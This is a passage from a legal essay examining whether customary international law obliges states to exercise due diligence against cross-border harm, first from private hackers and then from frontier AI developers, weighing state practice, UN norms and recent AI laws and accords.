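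Ridings had told government lawyers the year before that she would begin inductively, by mapping state practice, court decisions and scholarship across different fields. Her provisional map covered both sides of the dispute, with a primary obligation along the lines of *Corfu Channel*, a standard attached to other duties, and specific treaty obligations.

Oyarzábal praised the survey but warned against using environmental law as the model for every other field. Some of its rules may make no sense elsewhere, even though its practice is the most detailed and therefore tempting to copy. The International Law Association, a body of international lawyers, had already tried to find out whether different fields shared an understanding of due diligence (French and Stephens, 2014, *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*). According to Oyarzábal, its study group stopped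 because it never found a workable method for comparing them.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as evidence. Oyarzábal says that he and other members, including Forteau, Galindo and Oral, noted that treaties do not expressly use the term "due diligence", though they often express similar ideas in other words. Ridings will miss much of the evidence if she collects only texts with the exact phrase, but she may find due diligence almost everywhere if she includes every treaty that asks for "appropriate measures".

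Ridings and Oyarzábal agree that it is too early to decide whether due diligence is a primary obligation or a secondary rule. In *International Law Commission*, a page on her website, Ridings adds that states have been asked for examples of their practice for her second report. Governments began discussing the Commission's work in the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, on 26 October 2026, according to the committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). States' examples from outside environmental law will matter most, because a claimant whose trees have died can rely on the prevention duty whichever side is right, while someone whose computers have stopped working may need the broader duty.

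## What happened when lawyers tried to extend that duty to cyberspace?

Suppose a criminal gang in Northland breaks into the computers of a hospital in Southland, locks the patient records and demands a ransom. Northland's government had no part in the attack, but its police know who the gang are and do nothing. Southland wants to argue that Northland must take reasonable steps to stop the gang, as it would have to if a smelter in Northland were polluting Southland. But nothing physical has crossed the border, and the best-established version of the prevention duty concerns pollution.

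Governments and scholars have argued about this problem for over a decade. Their argument is the closest precedent for frontier AI, another digital field with little state practice. In 2013 a UN group of government experts agreed that international law applies to how states use computers, and governments have repeated this since. But that agreement doesn't settle whether any existing rule obliges a state to deal with private hackers.

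Southland would like such a rule because hackers are hard to trace. They route attacks through other countries, so a victim can rarely prove that a foreign government ordered one. Under a due diligence duty, Southland would only have to show that Northland knew about the gang, could have acted, and didn't.

### What the Tallinn Manual claimed

The best-known attempt to write down the law is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a handbook written by experts under the American scholar Michael Schmitt and sponsored by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. Rule 6 requires a state to use due diligence to stop people from using its territory, or computer infrastructure its government controls, for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. The experts presented the rule as existing customary law and relied mainly on *Corfu Channel*, where the International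 Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly let its territory be used against other states' rights.

No government adopted the Manual, so it binds nobody. Kenny (2023), writing in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly*, points out that the experts behind the first edition in 2013 disagreed significantly about due diligence. In a 2015 article, Schmitt acknowledged that states opposed the duty and urged them to accept it. Kenny sees no significant change in governments' positions between that article and the second edition in 2017. The Manual is therefore poor evidence of what states believed in 2017. Its reasoning could still be sound, because a duty can follow from an older rule even if governments haven't yet drawn that conclusion.

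### A patchwork of older duties

Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, reach a similar result without a special rule for cyberspace. Like McDonald, they treat due diligence as a standard of conduct that belongs to other duties. They argue that the general rules of international law cover every kind of state activity unless states have made an exception or a more specific rule. A computer is only a tool, so a rule that covers an act still covers it when someone uses a computer. They identify four sets of existing duties:

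- the *Corfu Channel* duty;
- the prevention duty, which they call the no-harm principle;
- the duty to protect the human rights of people within a state's jurisdiction;
- duties in armed conflict to ensure respect for the law of war and to protect civilians from the effects of attacks.

They found no evidence that states had exempted computers from these duties, and several governments had said the opposite. In 2020 Finland told a UN meeting that states must not knowingly allow activities on their territory that seriously harm other states, "whether using ICTs or otherwise". (ICTs, the UN's usual term, are information and communications technologies.)

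Only some of this patchwork helps the hospital. The law of war doesn't apply, because Northland and Southland are at peace. The patients are in Southland, so Northland will say they are outside its jurisdiction and it owes them no human rights duties. The prevention duty helps only if it extends beyond pollution, and the International Law Commission limited its 2001 articles to harm with physical causes. That leaves the *Corfu Channel* duty, which Coco and de Souza Dias read as not requiring physical damage.

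The duty applies only if the gang acted against Southland's rights. Coco and de Souza Dias think that hackers who attacked medical research organisations during the COVID-19 pandemic clearly violated the rights of the states they targeted, whatever damage they caused. But they accept that some intrusions, such as those that only copy data, may not violate any right. Some governments, including Britain's, also deny that a state breaks a separate rule of sovereignty by entering another's computers without permission. If the hospital is private, Southland needs to explain which of its own rights the gang violated.

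### Norm 13(c)

The main argument against a binding duty rests on a 2015 UN report. In paragraph 13(c), a later group of government experts wrote that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for computer operations that break international law. The wording is close to *Corfu Channel*, but the experts wrote "should" and listed the sentence among voluntary, non-binding norms. The General Assembly endorsed the report by consensus.

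Experts from 25 states, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, explained the norm in 2021. It applies once a state is aware of a wrongful operation from its territory, or another state has notified it in good faith. The state should then take all appropriate, reasonably available and feasible steps to detect, investigate and deal with the operation. The norm would fit Northland's police exactly, but it is not binding.

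Kenny thinks the label settles whether the duty is binding. The experts put binding law in a different section of their report, after governments had argued over the wording for years. He concludes that anyone who claims a binding duty is describing the law as it should be (*lex ferenda*) rather than existing law.

But the experts' list also includes norm 13(f), under which states should not damage critical infrastructure "contrary to [their] obligations under international law". That conduct is already illegal, so listing a norm as voluntary doesn't rule out a binding rule on the same conduct. The UN OEWG (2025), a working group open to every member state, also confirmed in its final report that norms "do not replace or alter States' obligations or rights under international law". The list does show that the experts could not agree on a binding duty.

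Governments had still not resolved this by July 2025, when the working group finished. Its report repeats the "should" of norm 13(c) and lists due diligence among the subjects on which states had expressed views "without prejudice to their positions". Digital Watch, which follows internet diplomacy, reported that the European Union, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed that the draft didn't better reflect their discussions of due diligence.

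### Counting the governments

*Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023), a paper that draws on a meeting of officials and specialists at the London institute Chatham House, tallies national positions up to about the middle of 2023. It names thirteen states that consider the duty binding and puts the total at over 25. The table adds two regional statements from 2024.

| Position | States | Date |
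|---|---|---|
| Binding duty | Costa Rica, Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden, Switzerland, and others | Mid-2023 |
| Against or unconvinced | Argentina, Israel, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | Mid-2023 |
| Undecided | Canada | Mid-2023 |
| African Union common position | 55 members | January 2024 |
| European Union declaration | 27 members, with support from several other states | 2024 |

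Eleven of the thirteen named supporters are European. Coco and de Souza Dias list more from other regions, including Australia, South Korea, Chile, Ecuador and Peru, but they count generously. For example, they include Australia, which had spoken only of "corresponding responsibilities". They also cite a 2020 EU statement, backed by twelve other governments, calling on every country to exercise due diligence against hackers. Kenny objects that this wasn't a statement about what the law requires, and he is right, since governments often call on each other to do things that no law demands.

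The regional statements could make the support look much broader. If both accept a binding duty, then adding the states outside those two regions that either paper names brings the total to 93 of the UN's 193 members. (The African Union's 55th member, the Sahrawi Republic, is not in the UN.)

That is a big assumption, especially for Africa. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a page in an online guide from the NATO centre behind the Tallinn Manual, quotes a paragraph from the African position that is about a state protecting people on its own territory from unlawful foreign operations. That paragraph alone would not help Southland, which needs Northland to owe a duty to people outside Northland. The European declaration covers due diligence, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5*, and many EU members had already accepted the duty individually.

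The tally is also becoming dated. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea published positions covering due diligence in 2025, so New Zealand's earlier position needs checking against the new one. By then Digital Watch counted over 30 countries that had published positions, but most countries still had not. Many governments had asked for training in this area of law throughout the UN talks, so the lack of published positions probably reflects a shortage of specialists more than their legal views.

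China and Russia don't appear in the tally. According to *International law*, a chapter on the working group's talks (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), both want a new treaty because they think existing law leaves gaps and does not apply to cyberspace automatically. Southland could hardly cite either in support. But Israel and New Zealand, which said in the same talks that existing law was sufficient, had also questioned the duty, so governments that agree existing law is enough can still disagree about whether it contains this rule.

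Kenny adds that the states with the most advanced cyber capabilities do not recognise a binding duty. Their views matter if they are specially affected, but so do the views of victims. Costa Rica, which declared a national emergency in 2022 after ransomware attacks on its government, considers the duty binding.

### An exception, or proof of a specific rule?

Coco and de Souza Dias ask whether states have made an exception to the duty for cyberspace, so a government that denies the duty applies there must prove the exception. Kenny asks whether states have made a specific rule for cyberspace, which leaves the burden of proof on the government invoking the duty.

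If a court follows Coco and de Souza Dias, Southland must show that the gang's attack falls within a general duty. Northland must then use state practice and *opinio juris* to prove the exception. It could cite norm 13(c) and the five unconvinced governments, but over 25 others contradict them, so it would probably fail.

If the court follows Kenny, Southland has to prove a rule about computers. It could cite the same 25 governments, but Kenny knows of no state that has acted against hackers on its territory because it felt legally bound to. National computer emergency teams help one another stop attacks, but Israel calls this voluntary cooperation, and in *North Sea* the International Court of Justice gave little weight to conduct that states had reasons for other than legal obligation. Southland would probably lose, because it would have the burden of proof and there is so little practice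 to cite.

Kenny objects that a default rule would bind states without their consent. If a general duty of care applied to everything, he argues, it would apply to bank regulation too. Yet only non-binding standards cover a government that regulates its banks so badly that it sets off a global financial crisis. Coco and de Souza Dias can fairly answer that the duties they describe cover only certain kinds of harm, and that a foreign recession may not violate anyone's rights. But this answer also weakens Southland's case, since Northland can say that locked files fall outside those duties too.

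The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how broad the old rule is. If *Corfu Channel* covers every act against another state's rights, it doesn't matter that the gang used computers, but if it covers only ships and mines, Southland needs a new rule. So Southland should have to prove that the old rule is as broad as Southland claims before Northland has to prove any exception.

The Court's judgments don't settle this. Kenny connects Albania's duty to innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to cross coastal waters. His reading is hard to reconcile with the judgment, which lists freedom of maritime communication and the duty over territory as separate principles. But *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* notes that Albania had conceded the point about territory, so the judges never heard an argument against it.

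Kenny also relies on the Court's 2007 judgment about the Srebrenica massacre, which held that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide. He reads it as a warning against carrying due diligence duties from one field to another. The Court did say that the content of a duty to prevent varies between treaties. But it expressly declined to decide whether states also have a general duty to prevent others from breaking international law, so the case gives little support to either side.

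Governments' own statements are more useful. In its 2021 position, which CCDCOE quotes, Germany derives the duty from territorial sovereignty and applies it to "the cyber context as well". Britain replied that there was not enough state practice to establish a customary rule specific to cyberspace. That doesn't answer Germany, which never claimed to need such a rule. The United States better challenged Germany's premise by saying it had not found the state practice and *opinio juris* to show that due diligence is a general obligation at all.

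At least nine states, including Japan, Costa Rica and Romania, cite *Corfu Channel* in their positions on cyberspace. Their statements are evidence of how broad the old rule is, as well as of how it applies online. If governments now accept the idea as law, it does not matter whether they took it from scholars, as Kenny complains they did. His stronger point is that it is hard to tell whether a government is reporting what it believes the law to be or trying to change it. He accepts that the growing number of such statements may be the start of a new customary rule.

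Kenny also treats governments' own hacking as evidence against a duty. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand acknowledge low-level operations against computers abroad, and he says they consider these lawful. This suggests that they think many intrusions violate nobody's rights, and Southland would have to overcome that view. But governments' own hacking has little to do with whether they must stop private criminals at home.

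The age of the rule also affects whether objecting governments are bound by it. A government that first objected in 2020 was too late to escape a broad duty if that duty has existed since 1949, but an early and consistent objector could stay outside the duty if it is only now forming.

### How much would the duty demand?

Even if Southland proves the duty exists, the duty's supporters disagree about how much Northland must have known to breach it. Coco and de Souza Dias would hold a state responsible for what it should have known. New Zealand's older position was that any duty should require actual knowledge. Northland's police know about the gang, so the result in the hospital case is the same under both standards, but a government that never investigates its hackers could avoid responsibility much more easily under New Zealand's.

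The Netherlands, following the Tallinn Manual, limits the duty to operations with sufficiently serious consequences. Coco and de Souza Dias think the Manual took this threshold from the prevention duty and wrongly added it to the duty in *Corfu Channel*. In their view, a state doesn't have to stop a brief attack on a minor government website because such an attack may not violate any right.

They also think the duty requires a state to prevent attacks as well as stop them, though the state breaches the duty only if harm follows. CCDCOE's guide describes due diligence as an obligation of conduct without a duty of prevention. Neither version would require Northland to watch all internet traffic on its territory. Kenny fears that a broad duty to monitor could give governments an excuse for mass surveillance and censorship.

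Attacks routed through other countries are another problem. If the gang uses servers in a third state, that state may have only minutes to act and may not know an attack is happening. *Back to the Roots*, an article in the *European Journal of International Law*, warns that a crisis could escalate if the victim and the third state hold fundamentally different views of their duties.

Governments have practical reasons to keep the duty vague or voluntary. A breach would allow the victim state to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the other state comply. A country with few computer specialists might reasonably fear that foreign governments would claim the right to disable servers on its territory because it acted too slowly.

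Hardly any of the duty's supporters rely on the smelter cases. Of the more than 25 states that considered the duty binding in 2023, only Costa Rica and Norway referred to the principle of transboundary harm. Most of the others that named a source cited *Corfu Channel*, in which Albania's duty depended on what it knew. A duty like that requires Northland to act once it learns about the gang, but it doesn't clearly require anything like the impact assessment needed before a smelter is built. These national positions therefore offer little support for requiring governments to inspect dangerous digital activities before they cause harm.

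In June 2026, UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) still listed the duty's legal status, the conduct it requires, the knowledge required and the threshold of harm as open questions. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, hopes the International Law Commission's project on due diligence will clarify them. Governments will continue their own discussions in a permanent UN forum that replaces the working group.

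## Does what states now do about frontier AI amount to a customary duty?

Suppose a frontier AI developer in Northland releases a new model that helps a gang shut down Southland's power grid. Southland could argue that customary international law already required Northland to make the developer test the model and deal with serious dangers before releasing it. It could try to prove this by induction, using only what states do and say about frontier AI.

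Those who argue that a customary duty exists must first state the rule precisely, because evidence for a looser rule won't support their claim. They need to show that a home state must require its developers to assess and reduce serious risks to people in other countries. A government doesn't follow that rule by funding safety research or by protecting only its own citizens.

The evidence doesn't establish a customary duty. The main acts demand different things of developers, the two leading home states avoid committing themselves, and none of the governments involved said it was acting because it had a duty to protect other states.

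### The evidence up to December 2026

| Act | Who adopted it | Does it bind? | Care required of developers | Does it voice an international obligation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | European Union, 2024 | Yes | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, keep models secure, report serious incidents | No |
| SB 53 | California, 2025 | Yes | Publish and carry out a safety framework, report incidents | No |
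| RAISE Act | New York, 2025, amended 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | No |
| Interim Measures on generative AI services | China, 2023 | Yes | Security assessments for services that could sway public opinion | No |
| Executive order on advanced models | US President, June 2026 | Not on developers | None, though they may submit models for review | No |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU, 2023 | No | Affirms that developers have a strong responsibility for safety | No |
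| Seoul Declaration and ministerial statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU, 2024 (not China) | No | Encourages risk assessment and safeguards | No |
| Resolution 78/265 | UN General Assembly, without a vote, 2024 | No | Encourages testing before deployment | Only existing human rights law |
| Resolutions 78/311 and 79/325 | UN General Assembly, without a vote, 2024 and 2025 | Only within the UN | None (they concern help for poorer countries, a scientific panel and a global dialogue) | No |
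| White House accord | US President and six companies, September 2026 | No | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | No |
| US-China AI dialogue | United States and China, September 2026 | Nothing suggests so | None | No |

Illinois has also taken up the subject, in Senate Bill 315, but a third American state adds little evidence of a customary duty. Custom depends on the practice of countries, and all three states are part of the United States.

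Since October 2026 the main developments have come from the United States and China. Their presidents discussed AI again in November, and members of Congress began rewriting a federal bill. Neither effort had produced a binding rule by 1 December.

### What the laws demand

The EU has the strictest rules. A company that offers a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the European market must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The company must also assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. These duties have applied since August 2025.

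California relies more on disclosure. According to A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law*, SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million. These large developers must write, carry out and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risk thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside evaluators, but the company largely decides the specifics. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

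Southland could cite *California SB 53* (2025), which uses the words "due care" in a finding at the beginning. The legislature wrote that it intended to create more transparency, but that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This is good evidence that legislators thought developers ought to be careful, but poor evidence that they imposed a general duty of care, because the finding contrasts due care with the transparency that the law was meant to create. Only California's attorney general can enforce the Act, through penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

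New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amended law caps penalties at $1 million per violation and postpones enforcement until January 2027. The Act has therefore not yet changed what any developer must do.

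China's Interim Measures have different aims. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, and cover matters such as unlawful content, training data and users' personal information. A provider needs a security assessment if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The assessment might catch some dangers that also worry Europeans, but a service that could do neither might not need one, even if its model were very good at breaking into power grids.

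*North Sea* requires nearly uniform practice for a custom this young. Described broadly, the European and American laws look fairly uniform, since all of them make developers examine serious risks and report serious incidents. They are much less uniform on whether a developer must make its model safer. The compute thresholds are also a poor guide to agreement. New York also uses 10^26 operations, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes, and so did a 2023 federal order that Stauffacher mentions, but this shows American lawmakers borrowing from one another. The EU's presumption of systemic risk starts at a tenth of that figure.

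### Protecting whom?

A customary duty between states has to protect people in other states, and the EU's rules are weak evidence of one. They require developers to deal with systemic risks "at Union level", and they apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever it is based. The EU is acting mainly as an importer seeking safe products. Southland needs evidence of how governments act as home states when their own companies endanger people abroad.

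China's Measures are even weaker evidence. They don't cover a company that develops a model in China but doesn't offer it to the public there. Several leading Chinese models have open weights, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make the models work and run them independently. The Measures don't require the developer to consider what a downloaded copy might do in Southland.

The American state laws are more helpful. According to A&O Shearman, California's law defines catastrophic risks as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The victims don't have to be Californians. New York's law depends on whether someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York, so it can also apply to a model that endangers people elsewhere. Both laws could make Southland safer, even though their drafters were probably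 thinking mostly about Americans.

Lawmakers sometimes do want to influence what happens abroad. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argued that a well-designed British law could change how foreign developers behave. It suggested a clause covering companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. The clause would protect Britain from foreign developers, but Southland needs the reverse. A UK government update on AI in September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill, so the clause remains hypothetical for now.

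### Why did they regulate?

Most of the governments' stated reasons have nothing to do with duties to other countries. The EU adopted the AI Act under its powers over its internal market and data protection. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states and spoke of shaping "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. He also cited the lack of a comprehensive federal framework as a reason for acting. His hope that other states will copy the law doesn't mean he accepts that they are obliged to.

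Domestic politics explains a lot of the recent American activity. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the midterm elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. That gives politicians a good reason to regulate developers that has nothing to do with international law.

The General Assembly came closest to invoking a legal obligation. In resolution 78/265, it called on states to refrain from using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law, and encouraged them to promote testing and risk reduction before deployment. Southland could cite the first passage as evidence that existing law applies to AI, but that passage concerns human rights law. The second passage is closer to the rule Southland wants, but there the Assembly only encouraged states to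 act. The resolution also excludes military AI. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, which makes it a little harder for a government to disown the text but doesn't make testing or risk reduction obligatory.

### The United States as a home state

Few countries are home to frontier AI developers, so few have had the chance to follow Southland's rule. A small number of examples of states following it might therefore be enough, provided they included the United States and China. Both are specially affected, as are the many countries exposed to their companies' models.

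The American federal government has repeatedly changed its approach. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers to test their systems (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). It then imposed some requirements through an executive order, an instruction from the president to federal agencies. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. On 2 June 2026 he signed another, which lets companies submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before public release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) says the new arrangement closely mirrors the requirement he revoked.

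The new order makes participation in the review voluntary, and a government that accepted a duty to control its developers could hardly leave each of them free to decline. Southland could say that even a president who disliked regulation came to think a review was necessary. But Newsday (2026) reports that Trump postponed an earlier ceremony because he feared a similar policy would weaken America's technological edge.

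Foreign governments also couldn't see how the review was supposed to work. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, advocacy groups objected to the confidential process and asked Trump to publish the framework behind the review. Other states knew the review existed, so it counts as practice to that extent, but they couldn't treat its unpublished details as examples of the care a home state should demand.

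Twenty days later, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI.) Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers. Companies should have controls that monitor their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees all this. The controls should also stop models from accidentally hacking into other systems.

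The accord describes a quite demanding standard of care, in some ways more demanding than SB 53's, but it is one page long and legally unenforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Microsoft's heads and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Northland could cite this, because a moral commitment doesn't count as *opinio juris*. But the remark is limited evidence, because Trump was describing the companies' promises to the government, which are a separate matter from what the United States owes Southland. His other remarks are more damaging to Southland. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", although he added that the technology needed watching.

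The remark is strong evidence that the United States has not accepted a customary duty. It would not alone make the United States a persistent objector, because opposing new regulation isn't quite the same as denying an existing duty. But if a customary duty later began to form, American lawyers could use statements like this to start building a persistent objection.

### Washington against the states

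The laws of California and New York count as American practice, but the federal government has been trying to override such laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the main federal attempts over the following year were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. State AI laws therefore remain in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

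This contradiction weakens the state laws as evidence of custom, just as conflicting decisions weakened the Greek record in Germany's case against Italy. California deserves particular attention because many of the leading developers are based there, but Southland can't present SB 53 as the settled view of the United States while the president is looking for ways to defeat such laws.

Congress could end the contradiction. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its original text would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Lori Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*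 (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan's Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump will still be president when they take over in January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. A bill that may never pass adds very little to state practice, though it shows what some politicians want.

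### China, and what the two governments have agreed

China's government talks more readily about controlling AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping, at his meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. China had also signed the Bletchley Declaration. But Xi was proposing cooperation and did not say that either country already owed the other a duty to supervise its companies.

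The U.S. and Chinese governments announced their AI dialogue in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both announcements, which are almost identical, though the White House uses "SI" where China's State Council uses "AI". They describe a dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, but they don't require developers to do anything.

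On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. In the same speech, he warned that their approaches would "not always converge" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Shenzhen, Trump, who had been reluctant to add guardrails in September, announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

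Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The agreement would be significant if both militaries followed it, but it concerns how governments use AI and does not address how they should supervise private developers.

### What voluntary texts can prove

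Most international texts on frontier AI are voluntary, so much depends on what lawyers can infer from commitments that were not meant to be legally binding. The International Law Commission has been studying such commitments between governments since 2023, with Mathias Forteau as special rapporteur. In 2026 it provisionally adopted five draft conclusions. Santalova's *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* sets them out alongside Forteau's original proposals.

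Draft conclusion 3 defines a non-legally binding international agreement as a written agreement between states, between international organisations, or between the two, that does not itself create rights or obligations under international law. Whether an agreement binds depends on what the participants intended. If the text expressly calls itself non-binding, draft conclusion 5 treats this as "normally sufficient" proof of their intention. "Normally" allows for a text that contradicts itself, for example by including a procedure for settling legal disputes. Without such a label, lawyers have to infer the intention from other evidence.

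The texts on frontier AI fall on both sides of this definition:

- **The Bletchley and Seoul declarations** fit it, because governments adopted them in writing. They use the language of political statements, with verbs such as "affirm", "encourage" and "resolve".
- **The White House accord** falls outside it, because six of the parties are companies or their executives.
- **The Frontier AI Safety Commitments**, which 16 companies first made at the Seoul summit, also fall outside it. They contain the most specific promises from Seoul, including one not to develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below agreed limits.
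- **The understanding on military AI** falls outside it for now, because nobody has published a written version.

A pledge that falls outside the definition can still be evidence of custom, because the definition only sets the scope of the Commission's topic, and custom can arise from spoken statements and many kinds of government conduct. A company's promise to test its models isn't state practice, but a government's conduct is when it organises the promise, signs it and then checks whether the company keeps it. The accord therefore shows that the United States wanted developers to take care and chose to ask them to rather than order them to.

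A voluntary label also doesn't prove that no duty exists, as the argument over norm 13(c) and hackers showed. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that developers of the most powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and recognised that many of AI's risks are international. A government that signed the declaration can't easily claim later that it didn't know such models might harm people abroad.

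A voluntary text cannot prove *opinio juris* without other evidence. If states began to comply with the Bletchley Declaration and to protest when others didn't, and both sides argued in terms of legal rights, a customary rule could start to develop from the text. Members of the Commission have discussed the role of non-binding agreements in forming custom, and some urged caution. Forteau expects to propose draft conclusions in 2027 on the legal implications of these agreements.

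### The case for an emerging rule

Southland's best argument is the direction in which state practice is moving. In 2022 no major jurisdiction had a law specifically requiring frontier AI developers to manage catastrophic risks. By the end of 2026 the EU and California, where many of the developers work, had such laws in force, and New York's was weeks from taking effect. The United States and China had both signed a declaration on developers' responsibility. Even Trump, who had revoked one system of review, introduced another and then announced joint guardrails with Xi.

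State conduct is also converging. Governments repeatedly ask developers to look for dangerous capabilities before release, put safeguards in place, and report serious failures. A customary rule can't require identical laws from every country, and due diligence lets each government choose its own methods. No government in this record claims a right to let its companies endanger foreigners. Three years is a short time for a custom to form, but not necessarily too short, and the countries with the most at stake have taken part.

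Southland could more easily defend a narrower rule, that a home state must warn other countries about a serious AI incident that threatens them. The US-China channel is at least a practice between states, and laws that make developers report incidents would give a home state the information it needs to warn others. But one channel that two countries chose to set up falls far short of a general custom, and reports under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to Southland.

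### The case against

Northland's lawyers would start with *opinio juris*. Like Denmark and the Netherlands in *North Sea*, Southland can't show that states acted out of a sense of legal obligation. Markets, elections, national security and worry about the technology are enough to explain these acts without a duty to other states.

In practice, the EU mostly protects its own market, China concentrates on services to its own public, and the US government lets companies decide whether to participate. Stauffacher, citing a UN advisory body, reports that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the main international AI governance initiatives. Many of these countries have no frontier developer to regulate, so their inaction is not evidence for or against a duty. They are also among the states that such a duty would protect.

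The voluntary texts also strengthen Northland's position, because governments have had several chances to write a binding duty and have mostly chosen not to. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom didn't sign even the political declaration.

Northland has a much stronger case than Southland. Southland can show that governments increasingly expect frontier AI developers to take care, and that some now require it by law, but not that states accept a duty to one another to require it. A rule might grow from this practice, but calling it an "emerging rule" would be misleading if that suggested the rule already had some legal force.

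### What would change the result

A US federal statute would help Southland's case a good deal, particularly if it required developers to reduce risks to people abroad. It would settle the dispute between the federal government and California, and would give Southland binding practice from the country with many of the leading developers. Comparable Chinese rules that covered models released only abroad would help just as much. If the two governments put their promised guardrails in writing, lawyers could check whether they had agreed on standards for developers or only on further meetings.

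Even a large collection of statutes would be incomplete evidence of a customary duty without *opinio juris*. The most valuable evidence would be a government's statement that it regulates its developers because it owes this to other states. The EU could say this in a statement about the AI Act, and any government could say it when the Commission asks for examples of its due diligence practice. Statements from exposed countries matter too, especially if they come from several regions and refer to a legal duty instead of asking for help or cooperation.

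How governments react to an incident may be better evidence of whether they accept a legal duty than any declaration. If Southland protested that Northland had broken international law by failing to supervise a developer, and Northland answered that it had supervised the company properly, both would be treating supervision as a legal duty. Northland might instead reply that it would investigate as a courtesy but owed Southland nothing. If enough home states gave that answer and the injured states accepted it, the practice would start to count against a customary duty.

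## Can a state duty to regulate frontier AI be deduced from existing law?

State practice doesn't prove that Northland had to make its developer test the model that later helped a gang shut down Southland's power grid. Southland's lawyers can still argue that the prevention duty, which states already accept for pollution, covers frontier AI as well. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

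1. Every state must use due diligence to prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to other states.
2. Training and releasing frontier AI models carries a risk of significant harm to other states.
3. Frontier AI developers train and release their models under the jurisdiction of a home state.
4. The home state must therefore take reasonable measures to prevent that harm.

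The argument has the same form as one for regulating a smelter near the border, and it is valid as long as "significant harm" means the same thing in the first two premises. If the duty covers only pollution, and frontier AI mostly threatens computers, the conclusion doesn't follow.

### Does the harm have to be physical?

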